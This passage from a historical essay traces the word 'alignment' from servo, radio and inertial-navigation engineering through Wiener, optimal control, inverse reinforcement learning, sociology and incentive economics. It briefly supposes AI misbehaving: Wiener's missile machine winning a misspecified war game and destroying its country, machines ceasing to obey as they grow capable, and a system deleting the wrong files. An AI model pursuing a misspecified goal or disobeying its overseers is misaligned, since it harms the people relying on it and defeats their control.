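Suppose someone has fitted the aerial's control transformer with its housing turned by 1 degree. The detector gives zero volts when the aerial is 1 degree past the ordered angle. If the operator orders 30 degrees, the motor turns the aerial until the signal reaches zero, which happens at 31 degrees. A meter connected to the error signal reads zero even though the aerial is 1 degree off. More amplification only makes the servo hold the aerial at 31 degrees more firmly.

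This fixed error combines with the lag. If *b* is the detector's offset, the motor responds to *e* + *b* instead of *e*, so the steady error becomes

*e* = *Ω*/*K* − *b*.

If the servo in the earlier example has an offset of 1 degree, the aerial is 0.9 degree ahead of an input that turns forwards at 10 degrees a second. When the input turns backwards at the same speed, the aerial is 1.1 degrees from it, on the same side. Averaging the two errors removes the lag and leaves the false zero of exactly 1 degree, much as the half turn of a lathe's test bar removed the seating error. The engineer has to measure the aerial's angle with something outside the loop, such as a telescope on the aerial and a landmark at a known bearing, because the servo's own signal contains the fault.

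Technicians correct this by zeroing the synchros. With the equipment at its own zero mark, they set the synchro serving it to "electrical zero", a position of the rotor relative to the fixed coils that manufacturers and users have agreed on. The Signal School described this work under the heading "Alignment of synchros". It noted that a technician could instead set all the input shafts and rotate every receiver until the whole system read correctly, but that the parts are usually too far apart to do this conveniently. Zeroing lets the technician adjust each synchro separately.

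To align a synchro transmitter on a 115-volt supply, the technician sets the equipment to its zero mark, disconnects the fixed coils and loosens the clamps around the synchro's housing. The technician then turns the housing until a voltmeter reads zero between the first and third coil terminals. This happens at two positions, half a turn apart, only one of which is correct. To tell which it is, the technician connects the third terminal to one side of the supply and measures the voltage between the second terminal and the other side. The 78 volts between the second and third terminals subtract from the supply voltage at the correct position, giving a reading of about 37 volts, and add to it at the wrong one, giving about 193. If the reading is above 115, the technician turns the housing half a turn and starts again. Finally, the technician sets the zero precisely using the meter's most sensitive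 range and tightens the clamps.

A technician without a meter could use lamps and headphones. The Signal School specified two 115-volt lamps in series, because a single lamp would burn out at the higher voltage. The headphones were for fine adjustment, with the quietest sound marking the zero. Some servos add a fixed voltage to the control transformer's output before it reaches the amplifier. The motor responds to the sum of the two voltages, so the technician has to bring that sum to zero.

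The standard military transmitters in the Army Materiel Command's handbook could have an error of up to 18 minutes of arc when stationary. A housing fitted 1 degree out causes more than three times that error, even if the synchro inside is perfect. Zeroing also does not check the mark on the equipment. If the aerial's north mark is painted 1 degree too far east, every synchro in the system can pass its test and the aerial will still point 1 degree wrong.

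### Aligning a radio receiver

In radio, "alignment" usually refers to a procedure in which a technician corrects differences in frequency, either in the factory or in the repair shop. Most traditional receivers are superheterodynes, which convert the signal from any station to one fixed intermediate frequency by mixing it with a signal from an internal oscillator. They do most of their amplifying at that frequency. If the intermediate frequency is 455 kilohertz, the oscillator must run at 1,455 kilohertz to receive a station at 1,000. The tuning knob adjusts the oscillator and the circuit that selects the station together, and their frequencies must stay 455 kilohertz apart across the whole dial. Engineers call this tracking.

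The receiver's oscillator must stay 455 kilohertz above the station frequency, so over a medium-wave band from 540 to 1,600 kilohertz it has to run from 995 to 2,055. The highest station frequency is 2.96 times the lowest, but the highest oscillator frequency is only 2.07 times the lowest. The frequency of a tuned circuit varies with the inverse square root of its capacitance, so the capacitance that selects the station has to change by a factor of 8.8 and the oscillator's by a factor of 4.3. Two identical capacitors on one shaft cannot provide both ranges. Designers therefore add a small capacitor, called a trimmer, in parallel with the oscillator's tuning capacitor and another, called a padder, in series with it. With suitable values, the difference between the oscillator and station frequencies is exactly 455 kilohertz at three points on the dial and close to that between them.

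The technician begins with the intermediate stages, feeding in a 455-kilohertz signal from a signal generator and adjusting each stage until the output is strongest. The technician then sets the generator and the dial to a frequency near the top of the band, such as 1,400 kilohertz, adjusts the oscillator's trimmer until the signal comes through, and adjusts the station-selecting circuit for the strongest output. Near the bottom of the band, at perhaps 600 kilohertz, the technician adjusts the padder or the iron core of the oscillator's coil. This slightly upsets the setting at the top, so the technician repeats the adjustments at both ends until neither needs further change.

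The intermediate stages can all be tuned to the same wrong frequency. If the generator produces 460 kilohertz when set to 455, a technician will tune every stage to 460, and the output will be strong. A station at 1,000 kilohertz now comes in when the oscillator is at 1,460, which is where the dial reads 1,005. The station-selecting circuit is then also tuned to about 1,005, so it weakens the station the listener wants. The technician could adjust the oscillator to correct the dial at one end, but the designer worked out the tracking for 455 kilohertz, so it will be less accurate elsewhere on the dial.

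Finding the strongest output is also less precise than finding a zero. For a single tuned circuit that passes a band 4.55 kilohertz wide at 455 kilohertz, an error of half a kilohertz reduces the output by only about 2 per cent. The technician cannot tell from the meter whether the circuit is tuned too high or too low without turning the screw. A synchro's signal, by contrast, reverses phase as it passes through zero, so it shows the direction of the error.

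A television or radar signal occupies a wide band, so the receiver's designer may tune successive stages to slightly different frequencies that together amplify the whole band evenly. To align such a receiver, a technician sweeps a test signal across the band, watches the response on an oscilloscope and adjusts the stages until the curve matches the manufacturer's reference curve. Tuning every stage for the strongest output at the same frequency would put the receiver out of alignment.

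### Aligning an inertial navigator before departure

An inertial navigator calculates the position of a ship, aircraft or missile without radio signals or landmarks. Accelerometers measure the craft's acceleration, and a computer adds up the measurements over time to find its speed, then adds up the speed to find the distance it has travelled. Gyroscopes measure how the craft turns, so the computer can keep track of which way the accelerometers point. An error in the starting direction affects every later position calculation, so before departure the crew has the system align itself with the local vertical and true north. A misalignment here is an angle between the true direction and the one the system uses.

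In older systems, motors turn the platform that carries the instruments until it is level and faces a known direction. In a strapdown system, the instruments are fixed directly to the vehicle. The computer calculates their orientation relative to the vertical and north and adjusts its figures to account for it, so no hardware has to move during alignment.

The system finds the vertical from gravity. On a stationary, level platform, a horizontal accelerometer reads zero. If the platform tilts by a small angle *φ*, in radians, the accelerometer reads about *gφ*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. A servo uses this reading as its error signal and levels the platform until the reading is zero. But accelerometers have a bias, a small reading *b* that remains when there is nothing to measure. The servo stops when *gφ* + *b* = 0, so the size of the remaining error is

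tilt = accelerometer bias / gravity.

A bias of 0.001 metres per second squared gives a tilt of about 0.0001 radian, or 0.006 degree. This tilt creates a false zero like that of the badly fitted synchro, but with a much smaller offset.

To find north, the system uses the Earth's rotation, which is about 15.04 degrees an hour. At latitude *L*, the part of this rotation about a horizontal axis is 15.04 × cos *L*, and that axis points north. A gyroscope whose measuring axis points exactly east picks up none of it. If the axis is off by a small angle, the gyroscope registers a little of the Earth's rotation, in proportion to the angle, and the system turns the platform or corrects its calculation until that reading disappears. A gyroscope also has a drift, a slow rotation that it registers when there is none. The system cannot tell a constant drift from the effect of a wrong heading, so it accepts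 a heading at which the two cancel. The error, in radians, is

heading error = drift of the east gyroscope / (Earth's rotation rate × cos *L*).

At 45 degrees latitude, the horizontal component of the Earth's rotation is 10.6 degrees an hour, so a gyroscope drift of 0.01 degree an hour gives a heading error of 0.01/10.6, or 0.00094 radian, which is about 0.05 degree. Over a straight flight of 1,000 kilometres, this error would put the aircraft about 0.9 kilometre to one side of its calculated track. At 80 degrees latitude, the same gyroscope gives an error of about 0.22 degree, because much less of the Earth's rotation is about a horizontal axis. The method fails at the pole, where none of the rotation is about a horizontal axis.

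Alignment takes several minutes, during which the aircraft has to stand still, although wind and loading will rock it. A longer wait averages out the rocking but does not remove a constant bias or drift, which affects every measurement equally.

The tilt error can stay hidden until the aircraft manoeuvres. At the end of alignment, the accelerometer's bias and the error in the calculated vertical cancel, so the navigator correctly shows no movement. If an aircraft with a strapdown system then reverses course, the accelerometer turns with it and its bias acts in the opposite direction, while the error in the vertical is unchanged. The two now add up to a false acceleration of 0.002 metres per second squared, which puts the calculated position roughly 350 metres out after ten minutes on the new course.

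Transfer alignment sets up the navigation system of a missile carried under an aircraft's wing, where it cannot stand still for several minutes to find north. A computer compares the missile's measurements with those of the aircraft's own navigation system and corrects the missile's until they agree. The aircraft usually has better instruments, but any error in its system passes to the missile. If the aircraft's measured heading is wrong by 0.05 degree, a missile that matches it perfectly starts with the same error.

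## How control theory treated the choice of objective

A servo cannot correct a badly chosen input. By 1960 some control researchers were asking how people could be sure of giving a machine the right objective, though they did not call this alignment.

### Wiener's argument about purposes

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he argued that people who cannot correct a machine in time must be sure of the purpose they give it. Automation was spreading quickly. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) reports that American manufacturers had seven general-purpose digital machines in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later.

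Wiener began by rejecting the common belief that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it. His evidence was a checkers program that learned from its past games. A simple checkers program scores each possible move, using fixed weights for factors such as pieces gained and freedom of movement, and plays the move with the highest score. The learning program also stopped from time to time to work out which weights would best have distinguished its wins from its losses, then played on with those. After 10 to 20 hours of this, Wiener reported, it could beat its programmer. The programmer had chosen the factors but not the weights, and could not foresee the tactics that resulted.

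Wiener's next premise was that, although people could perhaps eventually understand any machine they built, the machine might finish its task long before they did. Similarly, a driver with working brakes will still hit a wall if he sees it too late.

People also need information to correct a machine. Wiener compared people who lack it to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because the body no longer senses the position of its limbs. In the same way, an off switch is of little use to someone who does not know when to press it. Wiener also described a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. To illustrate with invented figures, a factory that makes 20,000 unsaleable bottles a day will have made 3.6 million after 180 days, but an owner who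 counted the stock every week would find the mistake after 140,000. If the factory ran ten times faster, the owner would have to check ten times as often to limit the loss to the same amount.

A machine carries out the instruction it is given, which may differ from what its owner meant. Wiener imagined a learning machine that would decide when to launch missiles. Its designers could not train it on real nuclear wars, because fighting enough of them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity, so they would have to train it on a war game with rules for victory. If those rules did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win under them and destroy the country. He compared this to "The Monkey's Paw", a story in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death.

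From these premises Wiener concluded that people must make sure beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He limited this to machines that people cannot effectively interrupt once started, so an engineer could accept the argument and build a slower machine, or one that stops for inspection. The bottle factory is a weak example of excessive speed, since six months is plenty of time to count bottles, and a better example of an owner without the right information.

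Wiener also made an argument that does not depend on speed. People want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, he wrote, but complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. He expected the same conflict with machines as they became more capable. The danger here is that the machine will stop obeying, whereas the bottle factory does exactly what its owner told it to do.

The word "align" does not appear in the article. Wiener wrote of two agencies "coupled" in a common purpose, of people and machines that do not "gear together", and of rules that do not "correspond" to what we wish. "Correspond" resembles Hewlett's term for the agreement of shafts on the Panama Canal, but Wiener used it as an ordinary English word, not as a technical term.

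He had been making the argument for at least a decade. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* describes an essay he wrote for the *New York Times* in 1949, which the paper never published. In it he predicted that machines would do what we ask of them, and not what we ought to ask. This is a stricter standard than the one in the 1960 article. A factory owner may truly want maximum productivity and be wrong to want it. A machine that pursues it would then have the purpose he desires but not the one he ought to have chosen.

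### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, published a reply in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints extracts from it. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", except when it malfunctions. The version Freethink quotes includes "Wiener, to the contrary" in that sentence, so Samuel knew he was restating the belief Wiener had set out to refute. He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's intentions by rules the programmer specified.

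Samuel's reply is a good answer to the fear that a machine will develop desires of its own, but a weaker one to Wiener's main argument. The bottle factory needs no will to produce its surplus, which follows from the owner's instruction by the kind of rules Samuel described. The two men disagreed more about what "put in" means. Samuel had put in the goal of winning and a method for adjusting the weights, so in one sense he had put in everything the program did. But he had to run the program to find out what the weights would be, which shows that a programmer can be responsible for a result without being able to predict it.

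Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In a letter and several drafts of comments for the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) described Wiener's later writings as showing an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation. He preferred an earlier paper in which Wiener had said that the danger of machines was that they embodied our own stupidities and shortcomings, which Samuel thought was still true. This view is closer to Wiener's 1960 article than Samuel allowed, since choosing the wrong purpose for a machine is also a human shortcoming.

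One of these drafts does use the word "aligned", but to mean taking sides, not to describe the purposes of machines. Samuel wrote that Wiener had "aligned himself with" a type of short-sighted gadgeteer whom Wiener had criticised.

### Two best controllers for the same machine

While Wiener and Samuel argued, control engineers were developing optimal control, a method for calculating the best controller for a given objective function. The smallest useful case has one variable, *x*, which is the distance of something from where it should be. The controller chooses *u*, the rate at which *x* changes:

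d*x*/d*t* = *u*.

The designer wants *x* to become small, but moving fast uses power and wears out the machine. An objective function can include both concerns by adding up, over all future time,

*J* = ∫ (*q x*² + *r u*²) d*t*.

The weight *q* is the penalty for being off target and *r* is the penalty for moving. Both are positive, and the best controller has the lowest total, *J*. Squaring makes errors to the left and right count equally, and makes an error of 10 count a hundred times as much as an error of 1. Designers also like squares because they lead to a simple answer.

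Suppose that the controller moves in proportion to the error, so *u* = −*kx*. The error then shrinks exponentially from its starting value *x*₀, and the total cost comes to

*J* = ½ *x*₀² (*q*/*k* + *rk*).

A larger *k* reduces *q*/*k*, the cost of being off target, but increases *rk*, the cost of moving. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, which gives

*k* = √(*q*/*r*).

A controller that does not move in proportion to the error cannot do better. With this value of *k*, the quantity inside the integral equals *r*(*u* + *kx*)² minus *rk* times the rate of change of *x*². Between the start and the target, the subtracted part adds a fixed *rkx*₀² to the integral, whatever the controller does. The squared part is never negative, and it is zero only if *u* = −*kx* throughout.

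This controller is the simple servo of the previous section, whose motor turned the load at a speed proportional to the error, and *k* is its velocity constant. Suppose an aerial is 10 degrees off target. If *q*/*r* is 4, the best *k* is 2 per second, so the aerial starts turning at 20 degrees a second and is within 1.4 degrees of the target after one second. If *q*/*r* is 1/4, the best *k* is 1/2 per second, so the aerial starts at 5 degrees a second and takes four seconds to get as close. The table compares the total costs of the two controllers.

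| Weights | Cost with *k* = 2 | Cost with *k* = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| *q* = 4, *r* = 1 | 200 | 425 |
| *q* = 1, *r* = 4 | 425 | 200 |

Each controller is optimal under one pair of weights, but under the other pair its weighted sum is more than twice the minimum. A designer cannot learn from either calculation which weights to choose. The fast controller may suit a radar that has to find an aircraft, and the slow one may suit an aerial on a weak mast, but the designer must already know about the aircraft or the mast. Designers often try some weights, simulate the system, and adjust the weights until they like the result.

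Control engineers knew that an "optimal" controller could still disappoint its users. The model of the machine may be wrong, and the formula above has no term for things like noise or a person standing in the aerial's way. A designer could add such terms, but a formula that covered everything might be too complicated to solve.

### Kalman's inverse problem

In 1964 the control theorist Rudolf Kalman reversed the usual problem of calculating a controller from an objective. He started with a controller and asked whether it was optimal for any quadratic objective, and if so, which.

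In the one-variable case, *k* = √(*q*/*r*), so a controller with any positive *k* is optimal for every pair of weights in which *q*/*r* = *k*². An observer can therefore infer the ratio from the machine's behaviour, but not the weights themselves. If *k* = 3, the ratio must be 9, but the machine would behave identically with weights of 9 and 1, 18 and 2, or 900 and 100. The servo in the previous section, with a velocity constant of 100 per second, is optimal for a designer who weights errors 10,000 times as heavily as movement, even if its builders never thought about weights.

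Every *k* above zero is optimal for some choice of positive weights, but a negative *k*, which would drive the aerial away from its target, is optimal for none. Calling a controller of this type "optimal" without naming the objective therefore rules out a negative *k* but gives no other information about the controller's quality.

With a heavier load, optimality rules out more. If the motor sets the load's acceleration instead of its speed, the controller needs to respond to the speed *v* as well as the error, so that *u* = −*ax* − *bv*. Let the objective charge for *x*², *v*² and *u*², with weights *q*, *p* and *r*. The best controller then has

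*a* = √(*q*/*r*) and *b*² = 2*a* + *p*/*r*.

Since *p* cannot be negative, *b*² must be at least 2*a*. The damping ratio of this system is *b*/(2√*a*), so it must be at least 1/√2, or about 0.71. A servo with a ratio of 0.35, which overshoots by almost a third, is not optimal for any choice of these weights. Neither is one with a ratio of 0.6, although the British radar manual gives 0.6 to 0.8 as the common range. A user who wanted the load near its target quickly and did not mind a slight overshoot could reasonably prefer 0.6, but that preference does not fit a quadratic formula of this form.

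### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Reinforcement learning is a branch of AI in which a program learns by trial which actions earn the most total reward over time. The reward function gives each situation a number, and does the same job as the cost in optimal control, with the sign reversed. In 1998 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed studying the inverse problem of working out from an agent's behaviour what reward it is maximising. He was interested partly in whether reinforcement learning was a good model of how animals and people learn, and testing that would require knowing what they find rewarding.

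Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, set out methods for inferring a reward function from observed behavior. They began by describing all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. A policy, which a control engineer would call a control law, is a rule that gives the action for each situation. It is optimal for a reward function if no other policy would earn a higher total under that function.

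Observing optimal behavior may reveal little about the rewards behind it. Suppose a robot can go to either of two rooms at each step and collects the reward of the room it chooses. An observer sees that it always goes to the right-hand room and stays there. This is optimal whenever the right-hand room's reward is at least as high as the left-hand room's. The rewards could be 1 and 0, 100 and 0, or 0 and −5. They could also both be zero, since every choice would then be equally good. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture from the Indian Institute of Science, presents the same difficulty and explains that researchers add a secondary objective to pick one reward function from the many that fit.

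Ng and Russell preferred reward functions under which departing from the observed policy would lose a lot of reward, which excludes a reward function that is zero everywhere. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, they also added an adjustable penalty on the size of the rewards, so that only a few situations would have a nonzero reward. These preferences are sensible, but they come from the researchers and not from the robot, so someone who infers an objective this way still has to choose an objective for the inference.

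Two of their three algorithms require the complete policy. One handles situations few enough to list in a table, and the other handles very large or infinite numbers of them by writing the reward as a weighted sum of simpler functions. The third works from examples of behaviour, which are usually all that an observer of a person or animal has.

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a program could perform nearly as well as an expert, measured by the expert's own unknown reward, without ever identifying that reward. But a reward function that explains old behaviour can fail in new circumstances. Suppose the robot is in the left-hand room with ten steps to go, and entering the right-hand room now carries a penalty of 50. If each step earns 1 in the right-hand room and 0 in the left, the robot would gain at most 10 by moving, before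 the penalty, so it should stay. If the rewards are 100 and 0, it would gain 1,000, so it should move. An observer who had watched the robot only when there was no penalty could not tell which it would do.

### What passed from control theory to AI

The mathematics of inverse reinforcement learning comes from control theory. Ng and Russell worked with Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves step by step between states with probabilities that depend on its actions. Richard Bellman developed the equations for the value of each state, now called the Bellman equations, in the 1950s for planning and control. With them, a programmer can state an objective as a sum over time and calculate the best action at each step, as with the integral of *qx*² + *ru*² for the aerial.

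The link with Kalman's inverse problem was explicit by 2010 at the latest. *Inverse optimal control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, a paper from that year, uses the control theorists' name for the problem and discusses Ng and Russell's work as part of the same research. It credits them with finding that a continuum of cost functions can make one control law optimal, which is a more general form of the result that *k* fixes only a ratio. Some researchers still prefer "inverse optimal control" to Russell's term because reinforcement learning normally assumes an unknown environment, while the inverse problem usually takes the environment as known.

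None of this proves that Russell got the question from Kalman, since someone who asks what an animal is trying to maximise can arrive at the inverse problem without having read any control theory. The inherited mathematics and the later recognition that the problems match are stronger evidence of a connection than the similarity between their questions.

Wiener's warning was also cited by name in AI research. *Toward Ethical AIED* (Porayska-Pomsta and Holmes, 2022) describes how Russell used Wiener's observations in a 2019 book to question the basic assumptions of the field, which had long judged a machine's intelligence by how well it achieved an objective specified in advance. By then Russell had been writing about AI "aligned" with human values for five years. The documents therefore show that ideas about objectives passed from cybernetics and control theory into AI. But the terms that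 came with them were "purpose", "cost" and "optimal", and the word "alignment" must have reached Russell some other way.

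## Alignment of conduct and interests, and its early use for artificial agents

People in politics, sociology and economics spoke of aligning human beings during the same period that engineers were aligning shafts and spindles. Some of these uses are much closer to the AI sense than the mechanical sense is.

### Taking sides

In politics, being aligned means taking a side, and that side is the reference. The governments that founded the Non-Aligned Movement in Belgrade in 1961 declined to join either the American or the Soviet bloc. They did not consider this a misalignment that needed correcting, like a motor shaft out of line with its pump, because they did not accept either bloc as a reference.

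The moral alignments of *Dungeons & Dragons* may have grown out of this sense. A commenter on Mark Liberman's Language Log post *Interpersonal and socio-cultural alignment* (2025) remembered reading that the game took the term from *Chainmail*, an earlier set of rules for battles between Law and Chaos. In *Chainmail*, a creature's alignment was the side it would fight for. The first edition of *Dungeons & Dragons* let players choose lawful, neutral or chaotic characters. In 1976 Gary Gygax, one of the game's designers, added a second scale from good to evil. Most versions now combine the two scales into nine alignments, including lawful evil, which can describe a tyrant, and chaotic good, which can describe Robin Hood.

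The game may have helped the word to spread, as Liberman suspects, but it is a less convincing source for the AI sense. Nobody would call a lawful evil tyrant in the game misaligned, since lawful evil is his alignment, but an AI system with his goals would be misaligned because AI researchers compare a system's goals with somebody else's. The older *Chainmail* sense, in which a creature is aligned with one army or the other, is closer to the AI sense, but it is also an ordinary use of the word in politics.

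Liberman's counts of research documents are inconclusive. He compared them with counts for the word "results" to account for the growth of the literature.

| Years | Documents with "alignment" | Per 100 documents with "results" |
|---|---|---|
| 1970–74 | 19,000 | 9.5 |
| 1975–79 | 31,700 | 9.1 |
| 1980–84 | 56,900 | 16 |
| 1985–89 | 119,999 | 39 |
| 2010–14 | 1,220,000 | 161 |
| 2015–19 | 1,200,000 | 95 |
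| 2020–24 | 967,000 | 54 |

The word became slightly rarer, relative to "results", in the years just after the game appeared. It rose steeply in the 1980s, when the game was popular, but biologists were then starting to use computers to match up DNA and protein sequences, which they call sequence alignment. The count for "results" is also unreliable. It fell from 355,000 in the early 1980s to 305,000 in the late 1980s, although scientists were surely not publishing less, and this drop accounts for part of the jump in the table. "Alignment" peaked relative to "results" in 2010–14, then declined by both measures just as AI researchers were taking it up. There are too few AI papers to have a visible effect on the counts, which cover a million documents about subjects such as genes, teeth and wheels.

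### Fitting conduct to other people and to a culture

Erving Goffman's *Stigma* (1963) is about people whom others discredit, for instance because of a disability or a prison record. The headings in its third chapter, "Group Alignment and Ego Identity", include "In-Group Alignments" and "Out-Group Alignments". Goffman asks whether such a person identifies with others who share the stigma or with the wider society. Alignment here still means a kind of side-taking, although the same person may feel drawn to both groups.

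The sociologists Randall Stokes and John Hewitt gave the word a broader role in "Aligning actions" (1976). They belonged to symbolic interactionism, a school that studies how people work out shared meanings in everyday dealings. They called alignment a metaphor and gave it two meanings.

In the first, people fit their acts to one another to do something together. Two people carrying a table through a doorway each watch the other's pace and adjust their own. Neither is the reference for the other, and no outside standard sets their pace. The sociologist Herbert Blumer had described group action in much the same way in 1962, with each person aligning his action to that of others. Stokes and Hewitt wrote of aligning "individual lines of conduct", so their image seems to come from the phrase "a line of conduct" rather than from engineering.

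The second meaning, which mattered more to them, concerns the fit between what people do and what their culture leads others to expect. Misalignment is a discrepancy that people perceive between what is happening and what they think typical, probable, desirable or normal. An aligning action is something people do, usually by talking, to deal with the discrepancy. For example, a dinner guest who arrives an hour late explains that the train broke down. The guest is still late, but the host can now think of them as a punctual person who had bad luck. People also try to prevent the trouble, as when someone opens with "I'm no expert, but".

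According to Liberman, this second sense is "exactly" what people now mean by AI alignment, "or so it seems to me". He is about half right. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) had sent him a call for papers on making the "goals and actions" of AI systems agree with human values, and this too compares conduct with a human standard. The likeness is strongest in work such as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), which argues that developers should align AI systems with the normative standards for their social roles instead of with people's preferences. On that view, we would judge an AI tutor by what people may reasonably expect of a tutor.

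Most AI researchers have chosen other standards. Hu (2026), in *Value Alignment*, a lecture for a Stanford course, lists what we intend, what we prefer, what would be in our best interest and what is morally right. Any of these can conflict with what a culture expects. In some families, for example, relatives expect a doctor to hide a grave diagnosis from the patient. If a patient who wants the truth asks an AI assistant to explain a test result, an evasive answer may meet the family's expectations but not the patient's wish. Stokes and Hewitt's standard also included what is merely typical or probable. A self-driving car that speeds because most drivers do would meet that part of their standard, but what it does is probably not morally right.

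The two senses also differ in whether someone has to notice the misalignment. Stokes and Hewitt wrote of "perceived discrepancies", so in their sense there is no misalignment to repair unless someone perceives one. AI researchers would say that a system pursuing the wrong goal was misaligned all along, even if nobody found out for months. The senses also differ in what counts as a repair. If a system deletes the wrong files and then apologises, the apology is an aligning action in the sociologists' sense, but the system is not aligned in the AI sense until it stops deleting the wrong files.

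People do not always accept such repairs. *Resisting Alignment* (2015), a chapter on everyday life, criticizes most sociologists in this field for assuming that excuses and apologies restore order. It argues that people often resist efforts to align them and can use those efforts as weapons in a conflict. A manager who demands an explanation from an employee may be showing who is in charge.

Some AI research is closer to the meaning that Liberman set aside. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) describes alignment as a repeated, two-way process in which both the people and the artificial agents can check values.

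Liberman found no citation of the sociologists in a 2016 talk on AI alignment by the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, or in a quick search of Yudkowsky's other work. He supposed that Yudkowsky took the word from the general language of educated people. Stokes and Hewitt had a similar idea forty years earlier, but the similarity is not evidence that anyone in AI had read them.

### Incentive alignment

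Economists came to use the word "alignment" through the principal-agent problem, which is how to get an agent, who does the work, to serve the interests of the principal, who delegates it, when their interests differ. For example, a shop owner cannot watch a manager all day, and the manager may prefer to take it easy even when this reduces profit. The owner can arrange the manager's pay so that what is best for the manager is also good for the business, which economists call incentive alignment.

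The theory is easier to date than the phrase. *Agency Theory*, an entry in Newcastle University's library of theories, traces the agency problem to work by Robert Wilson in 1968 and Kenneth Arrow in 1971. Leonid Hurwicz introduced a related term, "incentive compatibility", in 1972. In 1975 Steven Kerr published a well-known collection of failures, "On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B". The computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell describes Kerr's examples as misaligned incentives in his doctoral dissertation, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), but that wording is his rather than Kerr's.

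By 1985 the economist Oliver Williamson was using "incentive alignment" in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* as a label for theories that focus on setting the right contract terms before anyone signs, though there may well be earlier uses. In 1989 Kathleen Eisenhardt told management scholars that paying for results can "coalign" the preferences of agents and principals. Strictly speaking, such pay changes what agents earn, not what they prefer. Office use of the word has since become even looser. One commenter on Liberman's first post had raised a concern with a manager, who replied "I am totally aligned with you" without necessarily meaning that anything would change.

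A small example shows what the economists' alignment achieves. Suppose an agent chooses an amount of effort, *e*. It produces output worth *e* and costs the agent *e*²/2 in time and tiredness, so each further bit of effort costs more than the last. The joint surplus, which is what the two people gain between them, is

*e* − *e*²/2.

Output minus the cost of effort, *e* − *e*²/2, is largest when effort *e* is 1. If the agent receives a share *s* of the output but bears the whole cost, the agent's gain is *se* − *e*²/2. A little more effort then earns the agent *s* per unit and costs *e* per unit, so the agent stops when *e* = *s*.

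| Arrangement | Effort | Agent's gain | Principal's gain | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent keeps half | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Agent keeps everything | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Agent keeps everything, for a fee of 0.3 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

With a half share, the agent puts in half the effort that would be best for the pair, and a quarter of the possible surplus is lost. A full share removes the loss but leaves the principal with nothing unless the principal charges a fee in advance. With a fee of 0.3, both are better off than under the half share. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe this arrangement as selling the project to the agent. It works if the agent knows the cost of the work, can afford the fee and does not mind risk.

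Those conditions often fail. Suppose luck adds 2 to the output in a good year and subtracts 2 in a bad one. The agent who paid the fee then gains 2.2 in a good year and loses 1.8 in a bad one. Many people would refuse these terms or could not find the money. A principal who cannot charge a fee and can only set the share collects (1 − *s*)*s*, which is highest when *s* is one half, so that principal would choose a share that wastes a quarter of the surplus. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, recommends "agency rents" as a measure of what this problem costs the principal. The agent's gain of 0.125 in the first row of the table is such a rent if the agent had no better offer elsewhere.

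The reference in this example is the joint surplus. The principal would still like far more than one unit of effort, since the agent does the work, and the agent dislikes effort as much as before. A contract can thus align two people's incentives without making either of them care about the other.

### When the measure points the wrong way

Incentives become harder to align when the agent has several tasks and the principal can measure only some of them. Hadfield-Menell introduced AI researchers to the economist George Baker's 2002 model of this problem in slides titled *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The slides, which mention the 2016 Nobel prize in economics as recent news, distinguish two faults in a performance measure, "scale" and "alignment".

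Suppose a teacher can work on exam practice and on problem-solving. Each unit of effort is worth 3 to the pupils in exam practice and 4 in problem-solving. The burden on the teacher from each task is half the square of the effort put into it. The plan with the largest surplus of value over burden is 3 units of exam practice and 4 of problem-solving, which has a value of 25, a burden of 12.5 and a surplus of 12.5. But the school can see only test scores, which rise by one point for each unit of exam practice and are unaffected by problem-solving.

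If the school pays a bonus of 3 per point, a teacher who works only for the bonus does 3 units of practice and no problem-solving. The value is 9 and the cost is 4.5, so the surplus is 4.5. If the school doubles the bonus, the teacher does 6 units, the value and the cost are both 18, and the surplus is zero. No bonus can raise the surplus above 4.5.

If we plot exam practice on the horizontal axis and problem-solving on the vertical, the pupils' needs point along (3, 4) and the test's rewards along (1, 0), about 53 degrees apart. In Baker's model, the most that any bonus can achieve is the best possible surplus multiplied by the square of the cosine of this angle, which here is 0.36 × 12.5 = 4.5. If the test is marked out of 1,000 instead of 100, the school can adjust for the change of scale by paying less per point. But changing the bonus cannot correct the angle, much as more amplification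 did not correct the false zero of a servo. This is the closest the economists' sense of alignment comes to the geometry of a lathe, although the angle here is between lines in a diagram rather than parts of a machine.

Teachers usually care about their pupils and would teach some problem-solving without a bonus. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom warned in 1991 that rewarding test scores can draw teachers' time away from problem-solving. A fixed salary may then be better than a reward for the one task that is easy to measure.

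### Shapiro and Shachter's user and agent

*User-agent value alignment* (Shapiro and Shachter, 2002) applied the principal-agent problem to machines under the name of value alignment. Shapiro and Shachter described the problem as delegation without trust, in which the principal and the agent have different values and the principal offers incentives so that the agent will serve the principal's aims. In their version, the principal is a user and the agent is a technological artifact.

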